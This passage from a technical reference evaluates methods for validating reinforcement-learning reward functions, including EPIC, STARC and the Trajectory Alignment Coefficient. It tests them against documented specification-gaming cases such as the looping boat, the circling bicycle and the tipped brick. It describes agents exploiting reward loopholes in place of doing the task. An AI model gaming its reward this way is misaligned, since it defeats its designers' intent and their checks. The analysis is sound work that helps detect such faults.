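In the delivery example, the best policy for the faulty reward loses a quarter of that gap. Another policy leaves the depot with probability ½ in each step and then parks at the customer's house for good. Its expected return under the faulty reward is 5.33, the same as for shuttling, but under the reference reward it is 2.67, so switching to it from shuttling loses half the gap. This stricter measure suits reinforcement learning because training often stops before it reaches the best policy.

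Their family of metrics, called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), comes with two theorems for environments with finitely many states and actions. Together they say that for each metric d there are positive constants L and U such that

L × d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × d.

Any other metric with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

EPIC has neither property. Its upper limit depends on the size of the raw rewards, which can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same return. A loss can then cover most of the gap between the best and worst policies and still look small relative to those rewards. EPIC also lacks a lower limit, because it can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. Suppose a delivery attempt succeeds half the time. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure has the same expected value as a reward of 5 either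 way, so swapping one for the other doesn't change any policy's expected return. STARC treats these rewards as equivalent, but EPIC doesn't, because it removes only differences in shaping and scale.

That difference isn't always a fault. If a better vehicle raised the success rate to 90 percent, the first reward would be worth 9 per attempt, while the second would still be worth 5. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC not to depend on how the environment behaves, so that its results would carry over to new conditions. A designer who expects conditions to change after deployment may want a metric that distinguishes between such rewards.

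Skalse and colleagues compared metrics on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric. Measuring length differently raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. Two changes to how EPIC scales and compares its canonical rewards reduced its correlation to 0.052.

They also tried STARC on hand-written rewards for a robot arm, where they had to estimate the distance from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the reference, 1.26 for a reward with a second, unwanted target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite of the reference. The order is right, but the true distance for the shaped copy is 0, so a designer who saw only the 0.90 would have rejected a harmless change.

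STARC also takes more computation. The method used here needs the expected future return from each state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. Skalse and colleagues consider this easy to compute because it doesn't require finding an optimal policy. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating these returns is iterative and can take about as much computation as learning a policy, which these metrics are supposed to avoid.

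### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Nyanhongo and colleagues also tested EPIC with transitions missing from the sample. They used eight states and a constant reward with random shaping added, so the canonical reward should always be 0. With every transition available, EPIC's estimate was always the same. With about a third missing, its standard deviation over 1,000 trials was 2.84, and with 77 percent missing it was 7.36. Their own metric, SRRD, varied less, and they report that it did better than EPIC and DARD in several games and simulations when data were sparse.

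This problem matters less for hand-written rewards because a designer can run the code on any transition. But the problem remains if the reference exists only as recorded data, such as people's success labels for a few hundred trajectories.

*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC in its usual role, to measure how far reward models are from the correct reward. In the study, fine-tuning models that score robots from images reduced this distance in every environment. Agents trained on the fine-tuned models also learned faster.

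*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found almost no link between how close language-model-written rewards were to the benchmarks' hand-written ones, as measured by EPIC, and how well the agents did. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and the benchmark score was −0.08 on the Meta-World robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the simpler simulated bodies. The paper also used EPIC to find that repeated revision seldom brought rewards closer to the hand-written ones. On Meta-World, the distance was about 0.2 for three methods and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards.

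Several things could explain the contrast with the maze experiment. The distances in the maze ranged from nearly 0 to 0.9, while most of these rewards were already fairly close to the reference. The study also sampled transitions only from competent policies, the kind of sampling that failed to detect Mirage. Finally, EPIC doesn't measure how easily an agent can learn from a reward. A reward for stacked bricks and a correctly shaped version of it have a distance of 0, even if an agent learns quickly from one and makes no progress with the other.

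### Closeness to the expert reward in Gran Turismo

Ma and colleagues made a similar comparison for the racing game, using the reward that experts had refined over a long period for GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent. They calculated how strongly each reward written by a language model correlated with the experts' reward, then compared that figure with the finishing position of the agent trained on the new reward. The correlation between the two was −0.18. First place counts as 0, so the negative correlation means that agents trained on rewards closer to the experts' tended to finish slightly better, but this closeness accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in position.

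This was a plain correlation between reward values, not EPIC. Plain correlation ignores scale but not shaping, so an equivalent reward with different shaping could look unrelated to the experts' version. The agents had also completed only a fifth of the normal training. The result is therefore weak evidence about EPIC. It does support the researchers' conclusion that human-designed rewards are not necessarily the best, and it is a reason not to treat distance from an expert's formula as a measure of quality.

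A smaller experiment in the same paper is more worrying for validation. The researchers adjusted the weights of two reward functions that had produced poor agents until each correlated almost perfectly with the reward of their best agent. After retraining, one of the two agents finished in better positions but collided with other cars more than one would expect from the reference reward.

The reason may be that rare events hardly affect a correlation. Suppose that two driving rewards in canonical form share a speed term with a standard deviation of 1 and differ only in the collision penalty, which is 10 in the reference and 1 in the new version. Collisions are unrelated to speed. If one sampled transition in 10,000 is a collision, the correlation is 0.996 and the EPIC distance is about 0.04, as small as for the best learned reward in the maze. If one in ten is a collision, the distance is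 0.46. The designer has to include enough collisions in the sample for the distance to reflect a penalty that is ten times too small.

### Where a reference reward exists

All these metrics require a known correct reward. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with a correct reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks, and in validation the correct reward is in doubt. A distance of 0 shows only that the new reward matches the reference, including any faults. For example, a perfect copy of HumanoidBench's walking reward would still give high scores to robots that flail. Wulfe and colleagues warn that designers might rely on such metrics in place of other validation.

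A designer has something to compare a reward with in two situations. In the first, people trust a simple measure of success, such as whether the bricks are stacked, but an agent learns too slowly from it. The designer can then compare the detailed training reward with the simple one. If the added terms are meant to be potential-based shaping, the EPIC distance should be 0 apart from sampling error, and anything larger means the code or the theory has a mistake.

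This works only if the sample includes some successes. Without any, the simple measure is 0 throughout and its correlation with anything is undefined. Random movement almost never stacks bricks, so the designer would need demonstrations or hand-written transitions. The simple measure may also be incomplete. If it records only whether the robot scratched the patient's itch, the reward function's distance from it will increase when the designer adds a sensible penalty for pressing too hard.

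The other situation is a change to a reward function that stakeholders have already approved. Here the metric works like a software regression test, which checks that an update hasn't altered existing behaviour. A change that should affect only shaping or scale must leave the distance at 0. A deliberate change of weights will raise it, and stakeholders should see the transitions that contribute most to the increase. The discount factor needs separate approval, because EPIC assumes both rewards use the same one.

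Small changes can also add up. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so ten updates of 0.02 each could leave a reward function up to 0.2 away from the version people approved. Comparing each update with the approved version as well as the previous one reveals this drift.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead used the TAC to compare their rewards with known ones. They prefer it to training agents because it considers all the trajectories, not only the top-ranked ones.

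When no reference reward is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between reward functions obtained by different methods and looking for clusters. They argue that a large cluster is more likely to be right because several methods arrived at a similar answer. This argument depends on the methods making different mistakes. In Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues found that after they tuned the weights, rewards written by the same language model correlated almost perfectly with the best of them, so a cluster of such rewards may show only that the same model wrote them.

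## How well do metrics based on human preferences work?

Most designers have no approved reward function to compare a new one with, but they can usually find someone who recognises good behaviour. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which compares that person's ranking of a set of trajectories with their ranking by return. The person's ranking replaces a reference reward, and the designer can calculate the returns by running the reward code on each trajectory. TAC measures the degree of agreement over many pairs of trajectories, whereas an acceptance test gives a verdict on one.

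### Counting the pairs that agree

To calculate TAC, the designer goes through every pair of trajectories that the person has compared. A pair is concordant if the person and the reward function prefer the same trajectory, and discordant if they prefer opposite ones. Either can also rate the two trajectories as equal. The formula is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

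P is the number of concordant pairs and Q is the number of discordant pairs. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only for the person. When there are no ties, TAC is the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with driving rewards of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. These rewards rank a policy that crashes on one trip in ten above staying parked, while a person would probably prefer staying parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

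Without the risky policy, TAC would be 1, because the three single outcomes are in the right order. Only a comparison that involves chance shows that the crash penalty is too small. Raising the penalty to 91 would bring TAC to 1 for all four options, but a car that crashes on one trip in twenty would then have an expected return of 4.95 and still rank above a parked car.

TAC also ignores how much each pair matters. Suppose a stakeholder compares five pairs of drives, and a designer scores three candidate reward functions against the answers:

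| Preferred drive | Other drive | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | Stays parked | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Stays parked | Crashes | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Takes 20 minutes | Takes 30 minutes | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Brakes hard and misses a cyclist | Hits the cyclist | Agrees | Disagrees | Agrees |
| Stops gently | Stops a little less gently | Disagrees | Agrees | Ties |
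| **TAC** | | **0.6** | **0.6** | **0.89** |

Rewards A and B both score (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, although A's error concerns a slightly rough stop and B gives the higher reward to hitting a cyclist. C scores 4/√(5 × 4) ≈ 0.89. In a set of 100 pairs, the cyclist error alone would lower TAC only from 1 to 0.98. A designer can guard against this by making the most serious pairs acceptance tests that every candidate must pass, and using TAC for the rest.

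### Shaping and shared starting states

Potential-based shaping lowers the discounted return of an endless trajectory by Φ(s₀), the potential of its first state. If all the trajectories start in the same state, every return falls by the same amount, so their order and TAC stay the same. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Suppose one drive starts where the potential is 5 and has a return of 10, while another starts where the potential is 0 and has a return of 8. Shaping changes the returns to 5 and 8, which reverses their order.

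Recorded clips are also finite, so the shaped return of a T-step clip includes an extra γᵀΦ(s_T) from its final state. Shaping can therefore change the ranking of clips that start in the same state but end in different ones. Designers can avoid both problems by keeping the task reward separate from the shaping and calculating TAC on the task reward alone.

Multiplying every reward by a positive number never changes TAC. Adding a constant to every reward can change it if some trajectories end early, as it should. TAC depends on both the reward function and the discount factor, so the designer can calculate it with several discount factors to see whether the choice matters.

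### Two studies with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. The participants first watched 12 trajectories and saw a ranking that supposedly came from a domain expert. For each choice, they had to pick the reward function that better matched this ranking. The amount of help varied, and everyone tried all three versions:

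| Information shown | Choices of the function that trained better agents | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, TAC and a plot of the two rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, so reading the reward functions alone helped only a little. Three participants still chose correctly every time without TAC.

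The study favoured the metric in two ways. First, the ranking came from the game's task score, which the researchers also used to judge the trained agents, so the "expert" never made a mistake. Second, the paired functions were very unequal. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function avoided hunger on fewer than 2 of the 200 steps in an episode, compared with about 30 to 52 steps for the better one. The study shows that TAC can identify a nearly useless reward function, but it gives little evidence about whether TAC can distinguish between two reasonable ones.

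Most participants liked the version with the plot best, because it showed which trajectories the reward function had misplaced. Two complained that the score on its own lacked detail. Sanneman and Shah (2021) similarly argue in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* that people can teach an agent more effectively if they can see where its understanding of the reward has gaps.

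In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another group of 11 practitioners a harder task: tuning eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. This time the expert was one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of these pairs, with the returns of both clips updated whenever they changed a weight. Six of the 11 participants also saw the TAC.

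The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward function and tested them in 125 landings. On average, agents from the group with TAC touched the pad in 63 percent of landings, compared with 20 percent for the group without it. Participants with TAC also reported about 30 percent lower workload.

The difference is large, but the groups were tiny. The control group's average success rate was 20 percent, and its standard error was 20 percentage points, the largest possible for five participants with that average. One participant must therefore have had a success rate close to 100 percent and the other four close to zero. If one of those four had matched the successful participant, the group's average would have doubled. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have given about 0.08.

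It is also unclear why TAC helped so much. The control group could already check whether their weights gave the expert's preferred clip the higher return. If TAC covered the same pairs, it only saved participants from counting. A running total may still have made it easier to tell whether a change was an improvement, since participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with TAC and 50 times without it.

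Neither group came close to the game's own hand-written reward, which led to success in every landing. Muslimani and colleagues also automatically fitted the weights to all 148 preferences by maximising a smooth approximation of TAC. Agents trained on the resulting reward functions touched the pad in 70 percent of landings. Close agreement with an expert's preferences therefore doesn't guarantee a good agent. The preferences may not constrain the weights enough, or a reward function that ranks the clips well may be hard to learn from.

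### How many preferences TAC needs

In the 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether a small set of trajectories gives about the same TAC scores as a large one. For 54 reward functions in Hungry Thirsty, they compared the scores from small random sets with those from 1,200 trajectories. The average rank correlation was 0.80 with 10 trajectories, 0.83 with 12, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. Ranking 12 trajectories gives 66 pairwise comparisons, so even the smaller sets contain a fair amount of information.

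A stable score is useful before training only if it predicts the results of training. In Gran Turismo, TAC needed about 100 preferences to do this comfortably better than chance. Ma and colleagues took 400 preferences between trained agents from their video model and calculated each reward function's TAC from random subsets. For each pair of agents, they then predicted that the model would prefer the agent whose reward function had the higher TAC.

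The search had far fewer preferences when it used TAC as a filter. Each round produced ten preferences, but the filter ran before that round's training, so it had none in the first round and only 30 in the fourth and last. The filter still discarded half the candidates. With so little data, it may have discarded good reward functions almost as often as bad ones.

A rough calculation shows why small samples are unreliable. Suppose a reward function agrees with 75 percent of a person's preferences, so its true TAC is 0.5. If the pairs are independent and there are no ties, about 95 percent of measured scores will fall in these ranges:

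| Pairs compared | Effect of one changed answer | Range of TAC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | about 0 to 1 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 400 | 0.005 | 0.42 to 0.58 |

The ten preferences from each round in Gran Turismo compared only five agents with one another, so they were not independent and probably contained less information than preferences between ten separate pairs would have.

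The threshold of 100 may not apply elsewhere. Ma and colleagues used average reward over segments of a race instead of the return of a whole trajectory, and the agents were only partly trained. They also tested TAC on preferences that included the ones used to calculate it, which may have made its predictions look better than they were. Still, 100 comparisons at 30 seconds each would take 50 minutes, so a designer could reasonably collect that many before the first training run.

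### Checks that give a pass or a fail

CARD, by Sun and colleagues, screens rewards by comparing stored successes with stored failures. It takes its preferences from the task's success signal, so pairing each of ten successes with each of ten failures gives 100 comparisons without human labels.

This check never compares two successes, so it can't distinguish a gentle grasp from a violent one. Besides the averaging problem described earlier, the printed formula discounts the rewards before dividing their sum by the number of steps, which penalises long trajectories twice. With a discount factor of 0.99, a success that earns 0.8 in each of 50 steps scores about 0.63, while a failure that earns 0.9 in each of 200 steps scores about 0.39. The reward function passes even though the failure earns more in every step and its discounted return is more than twice as high.

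CARD's overall results don't show how much its check contributes. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, CARD did worse than the other methods, but it used only about a tenth as many training steps. The study switched 30 design choices on and off, but these didn't include CARD's check or the Gran Turismo filter.

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) propose a "driver's test" for agents. They call an agent aligned if its policy is optimal under a person's reward function, and they look for the smallest set of questions that separates aligned agents from misaligned ones.

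For example, suppose a car can take a short cut, which takes 10 minutes with two near misses, or a main road, which takes 14 minutes with none. The person prefers the main road. If a reward function subtracts t per minute and m per near miss, the short cut returns −10t − 2m and the main road −14t. The car will choose the main road only if m is greater than 2t. If the right choice at another junction requires m to be greater than 1.5t, that choice doesn't need a separate test, because any reward function with a positive t that passes the first test also passes the second.

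Brown and colleagues prove that a short test can establish exact alignment if the agent always acts optimally for its own reward function and that function is a weighted sum of features that the person also uses. The tester can ask for the weights, the rewards in particular states, or preferences between trajectories. Getting the weights is easy with a hand-written reward function, since anyone can read them.

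Questioning the person is harder. The proof assumes that people know their own reward function, but people who know it could give it to the designer. When people don't know it, Brown and colleagues suggest first inferring it from their preferences, so the test can be no better than those preferences.

The test also has to rule out reward functions that rate good and bad policies equally. If every reward is 0, the person's favourite policy is optimal, but so is every other policy. Brown and colleagues therefore require every policy that is optimal under the agent's reward function to be optimal under the person's too. Designers can apply the same principle in acceptance tests by counting ties as failures.

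Muslimani and colleagues object that checks of this kind don't measure partial agreement and consider only optimal policies. An agent is suboptimal for most of its training, and sometimes never becomes optimal, so how the reward function ranks mediocre trajectories also matters.

### A good score with a loophole at the top

TAC has the opposite weakness, because it gives mediocre trajectories as much weight as the best ones. Suppose a designer collects 12 trajectories from agents of varying skill trying to reach a goal, and the reward function ranks all 66 pairs correctly, so TAC is 1. The designer then adds a trajectory in which the agent circles to collect a bonus. The person ranks it last, but the reward function ranks it first. All 12 new pairs are discordant, so TAC falls to (66 − 12)/78, or 0.69.

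That score might look acceptable, yet a capable agent would learn to circle. A reward function that ranked the best trajectories correctly but misordered the worst could have the same TAC and cause much less harm. The designer should therefore check which trajectory has the highest return before relying on the score.

The example also shows how much depends on the choice of trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including qualitatively different behaviour, because trajectories from one part of a task may not reveal faults in another. For Hungry Thirsty, they partly trained agents on the task score and chose four trajectories each with low, medium and high scores. Such agents do badly because they lack skill. Behaviour that exploits a particular reward function can look quite different, and a sample of unskilled agents may not include it. For Lunar Lander, they used agents trained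 on several reward functions, which makes such behaviour more likely to appear.

All of these trajectories came from earlier training, so the check still depended on some training, but a team can reuse them for every new candidate reward function. A team without trajectories could start with human demonstrations or agents that imitate them, as Muslimani and colleagues suggest. It could then add imagined trajectories for the loopholes it fears most.

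### Do people add up rewards when they compare clips?

TAC assumes that a person who shares the reward function's values will prefer the trajectory with the higher return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) argues that this is often wrong for short clips. In one example, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the impact. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because only the second includes a penalty, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

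Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how much worse the agent did than it could have done. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)],

where V is the best return available from a state. In the grid where every move earns −1, take two clips that start six moves from the goal and last two moves. An agent that moves towards the goal ends four moves away, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. An agent that moves away ends eight moves from the goal, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, but anyone who knows the goal will prefer the first.

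To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught online participants to play a delivery game in which rewards were amounts of money. Fifty participants who had understood the rules then gave 1,812 preferences between clips. The researchers scored each model's predictions of these preferences with a loss, where lower is better. Random guessing had a loss of 0.69, summed reward 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50, 54 and 57 percent for the participants' actual answers. Regret predicted the preferences better than summed reward, but neither predicted individual answers well.

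A correct reward function can therefore get a poor TAC score on short clips. Suppose a person compares ten pairs of clips from the grid, and the total rewards are equal in four of them. Even if the function ranks the other six pairs as the person does, it scores only 6/√(10 × 6), or 0.77. The designer might then start changing a function that was already correct.

The two models agree when both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Designers who use TAC should therefore show people complete trajectories that start in the same state, which also removes the effect of shaping. The race segments in Gran Turismo were not complete trajectories, which may be another reason TAC needed so many preferences there.

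Even when people see complete trajectories, they may differ in how they treat luck. If a car runs a red light and arrives early without hitting anyone, a person who judges the outcome may like the drive, while one who judges the decision will not. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on their training and how the question is presented. A designer should therefore tell reviewers to judge only what happened, and ask about risk separately, for example by having them compare nine safe arrivals and one crash with ten days parked in the garage.

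## Would these checks have caught the documented failures?

The comparison below, made retrospectively for this reference, applies five checks (generic acceptance tests, a trace table, stakeholders reading the formula, distance to a reference reward, and TAC) to the seven cases of specification gaming. These cases contain nine separate faults because the brick reward had three. The closest published precedent is the driving review by Knox and colleagues, who ran fixed checks on reward functions that other people had written. They chose papers by publication venue, not by whether anything had gone wrong, so their review shows how often the checks flag a problem but gives little evidence about whether they catch failures.

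### Fixing the tests first

Once we know that the boat circled in a lagoon, it is easy to write a test for that behavior. To limit this hindsight, the acceptance tests have to be the same for every case. Four come from the starting set described earlier: the idle agent, the loop, minimum effort and the wrong direction. The fifth is the empty measurement, in which the agent produces the readings that earn reward without achieving what those readings are meant to indicate.

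The test compares each bad trajectory with a plain success at the task. If the reward function rewards intermediate stages, the test also compares the empty measurement with a genuine completion of the same stage. Each comparison is run with and without discounting, and the reward function fails if the bad trajectory earns at least as much reward in any of them. The imagined tester knows the task, the reward code and the simulator, but not what any trained agent did.

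A check catches a fault if it would have given the designers a reason, related to that fault, not to train on the reward function as written.

These rules reduce hindsight bias but can't remove it. People check for loops because earlier agents went in circles, and Knox and colleagues illustrate their loophole check with a drawing of an agent doing that. The Jetbot, the humanoid and the robot that scratches a patient's arm are fairer test cases because they are recent and had less influence on the checks.

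### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI gives no point values for the boat race, so the values here are invented. Suppose each target is worth 100 points, and a good race lasts 120 seconds and passes 30 targets. One lap of the lagoon takes 10 seconds and passes three targets, which reappear in time for the next lap. Over 120 seconds, the looping boat outscores the racing boat by 20 percent, the same margin by which OpenAI's agent beat human players.

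| Trajectory, 120 seconds | Targets hit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the race | 30 | 3,000 |
| Stays at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Circles past one target | 12 | 1,200 |
| Circles past three targets | 36 | 3,600 |
| Hits every target and stops before the finish | 30 | 3,000 |
| Drives the course backwards | 30 | 3,000 |

The loop test could miss the fault. A tester who circles in an arbitrary place might pass one target per lap, or none, and conclude that looping is harmless. Even two targets per lap would earn only 2,400 points. To expose the fault, the tester has to look for the densest group of targets and know that they reappear. Someone who assumed that each target gives points only once would calculate 300 points for the lagoon.

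The empty measurement doesn't depend on any of this. The score counts targets, but the goal is to finish the race. A test boat that hits every target and stops just before the finish line therefore scores the same as one that finishes, whatever each target is worth. A boat that drives the course backwards also gets the same score if targets count from either side.

If there was also a reward for finishing, as DeepMind's account suggests, both ties would disappear, but the best loop would still win because it scored more than a normal finish could.

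A trace table would also have caught the fault. Players want to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but no part of the score rewards either. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and an empty cell next to "finish quickly" would have made them examine that assumption.

TAC gives a different answer depending on which games are in the sample. Suppose that a person ranks the following games, again with invented scores:

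| Game | Person's rank | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes first, skipping a few targets | 1 | 2,600 |
| Finishes second | 2 | 3,000 |
| Finishes last | 3 | 2,200 |
| Runs out of time halfway | 4 | 1,400 |
| Never leaves the start | 5 | 0 |
| Circles in the lagoon | 6 | 3,600 |

Without the lagoon, there are ten pairs. The score orders nine of them as the person does and reverses the two fastest boats, so TAC is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Adding the lagoon creates five more pairs, all of which the score reverses, so TAC falls to (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2. Hardly any designers would train on a reward function with a TAC that low, though many would at 0.8.

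A sample of recorded human games would probably not have revealed this fault, because the vast majority of people would try to complete the course rather than repeat the loop. OpenAI suggests learning from human demonstrations as a remedy for the same reason.

Collecting more ordinary games makes the problem worse, because a single loophole hardly affects the score of a large sample. If the reward function ranks n ordinary trajectories correctly but wrongly puts one bad loop at the top, TAC is (n − 3)/(n + 1). That is 0.33 for five ordinary trajectories and 0.96 for 100.

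### The bicycle that rides in circles

The example of the bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained also uses invented reward values: a bonus of 1 for every metre closer to the goal, no penalty for riding away, and 50 for arriving. The goal is 200 metres away and the bicycle travels at 3 metres per second. Riding straight there earns 200 + 50 = 250.

Suppose the bicycle instead rides in a circle 10 metres across, far from the goal. On one half of each lap it gets about 10 metres closer and earns 10, and on the other half it moves the same distance away without penalty. A lap is 31.4 metres long and takes about 10.5 seconds. After 25 laps, which take nearly four and a half minutes, the bicycle has earned as much as it would on the straight ride, and from then on it earns more. But if the designer stops every episode after two minutes, the bicycle earns only about 115 by circling, and the reward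 function passes the loop test.

Discounting also changes the result. With ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, the straight ride has a return of about 30 and the circle at most about 12. The straight ride gets its bonus on every metre, while the circle gets only about a third as much per metre, and rewards more than a minute away add almost nothing to the return. A perfect learner with these settings would ride straight to the goal. An agent that couldn't yet steer without falling might still circle, which fits Parr's account.

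The loop test therefore catches the bicycle only because the rules require a version without discounting and the episode is long enough.

Parr's version gives the bonus for balancing. Suppose it is 1 per second. The straight ride takes 67 seconds and earns about 117, including the reward for arriving, so a bicycle that stays upright anywhere else for two minutes earns more. In this version, the minimum-effort test finds the fault. The trace table would mark the bonus in both versions as shaping, because neither serves any need beyond arriving at the goal, and the designer would then have to show that the bonus was harmless.

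### The brick that tips over

Popov and colleagues published only the corrected terms of their brick-stacking reward. The reward per step is 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for having it at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for having it stacked. One way to reconstruct the faulty version is to assume that the brick is 6 cm long and that the code measures its height at the middle of its underside. If the arm tips the brick onto its end, that point is 3 cm above the table, just high enough for the brick to count as lifted.

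The timings below are invented, and the smaller rewards for approaching the brick and the stack are left out. In each trajectory, the arm reaches the brick at step 30 of 150.

| Trajectory | Steps at 0.125 | Steps at 0.25 | Steps at 1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the brick and stacks it | 20 | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Lifts the brick and holds it | 20 | 100 | 0 | 27.5 |
| Tips the brick onto its end | 10 | 110 | 0 | 28.75 |

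An agent that hasn't yet learned to stack gains slightly more by tipping the brick than by lifting it, and tipping is presumably easier. Only a comparison with lifting reveals this fault, because a finished stack returns 65 and tipping returns just 28.75.

A tester who didn't know the story probably wouldn't have thought of tipping, but a more mechanical form of the empty measurement would have found it. A short program could rest the rectangular brick on each of its six faces, with the arm out of the way, and check that the lifting term stays at zero. The same program would test the repair. The repaired code would have to measure the height of the brick's lowest point rather than its centre, because in this example the centre of a 6 cm brick standing on end is also 3 cm up.

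The generic tests miss the other two brick faults. None of the tests includes a grip that is unsuitable for stacking unless the tester already knows that grips matter. The agent that held the brick without stacking it is an example of minimum effort, but the reward function passes that test because, with the published values, holding the brick earns 27.5 and a successful stack earns 65.

That comparison assumes an arm that always succeeds. As calculated earlier, an arm that stacks on fewer than one attempt in four earns more by holding on. Similarly, for the soccer player that vibrated against the ball, whether scoring earns more than vibrating depends on how well the agent plays. Tests that compare bad behaviour with perfect success can miss faults that matter mainly while an agent is unskilled, as every agent is at the start of training.

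### Humanoids that score without walking

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides the best direct evidence that some of these faults are visible without training. The researchers had found that learned policies could earn most of HumanoidBench's walking and crawling rewards while flailing. To rule out a quirk of reinforcement learning, which often finds strange policies, they scripted two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned at least 75 percent of the reference reward, comparable to the learned policies that raters had judged unnatural.

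The scripts closely resemble two of the generic tests, wrong direction and minimum effort. The study describes the walking reward as a product of posture, speed and control effort, none of which depends on which way the robot faces. A robot that walks backwards with the same posture, speed and effort would therefore earn the same reward as one that walks forwards, so the reward function would fail the wrong-direction test. A designer could discover this by running the reward code on a few made-up readings. Scripting a working policy takes more skill, but it also proves that the simulated body can perform the movement.

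Rocking in place is more surprising, because the reward includes forward speed. Either the robot gets credit for brief forward movements that its backward movements don't cancel, as the bicycle did, or the speed factor stays well above zero when the robot goes nowhere. The study separately measures average forward speed as a share of the 1 metre per second target. A robot that rocks in place would score about zero on this very simple second measure, which would have exposed the failure. But a robot that hops backwards along the course at the target speed would get full marks on both measures.

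Despite the 75 percent, the reward function may still rank walking above rocking, because the study did not score a natural walk, which might earn close to the maximum. But even if the order is right, the gap between the rewards is too small. Suppose a natural walk earns 1, a fall earns 0 and rocking earns 0.75. Rocking then earns more on average than trying to walk and falling more than one time in four.

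Fixing the problems the tests reveal would not have been enough, either. If the designer added a term for facing forwards, the reward function would pass the wrong-direction test but still contain nothing about how the legs should move. According to the study, such gaps arise partly because task descriptions usually state what the robot should achieve but leave out much about how it should do so.

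### All nine faults against all five checks

"Maybe" means that the result depends on a choice the designers could easily have made differently, such as which trajectories to sample.

| Fault | Generic tests | Trace table | Reading the formula | Distance to a reference | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rides in circles | Yes (loop) | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Soccer player vibrates | Maybe (loop) | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
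| Boat circles in the lagoon | Yes (empty measurement) | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Brick tipped over | Maybe (empty measurement) | No | No | No | Maybe |
| Brick gripped badly | No | Maybe | No | No | Maybe |
| Brick held, not stacked | No | No | No | No | No |
| Jetbot drives in reverse | Yes (wrong direction) | No | No | No | Maybe |
| Humanoid flails | Yes (wrong direction) | Maybe | Maybe | No | Maybe |
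| Arm presses too hard | No | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | No |

The generic tests catch four of the nine faults. The trace table catches three, including the soccer player, but the generic tests also catch two of those, so together they catch five. Three of the remaining four are in the brick reward, and the last is the dangerous force on the patient's arm.

The idle test catches nothing here. Similarly, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* screened candidates by comparing an expert with random movement, and the screen rejected none of them. One version of the paper's search had the same average success with and without the screen, 0.01 below the baseline.

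For the brick, the trace table would have marked all the intermediate terms as shaping, in both the faulty versions and the final one. That label is a reason to examine the terms more closely, but it doesn't identify the wrong reference point or the gap between two rewards. The Jetbot's speed and alignment terms both trace to a real need, and the only fault is in multiplying them. For the patient's arm, a need for gentleness would have traced to the contact-force term, but the table would have helped only if somebody had also written down the force at which contact becomes painful.

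The case histories suggest that reading the formula is a weak check, since people who knew the task had read or written each of these reward functions and gone ahead with it. In the user study by Muslimani and colleagues, six of the 11 practitioners did no better than guessing when they had only the reward functions. One commented that it was very hard to look at a reward function and guess what would happen. Participants also took longer with only the reward functions, averaging 661 seconds compared with 334 when they had TAC, although the difference was not statistically significant. A reader from outside the project might still notice something the designers had taken for granted. For example, a player might object that finishing the race earns nothing, and a patient might ask how hard the robot is allowed to press.

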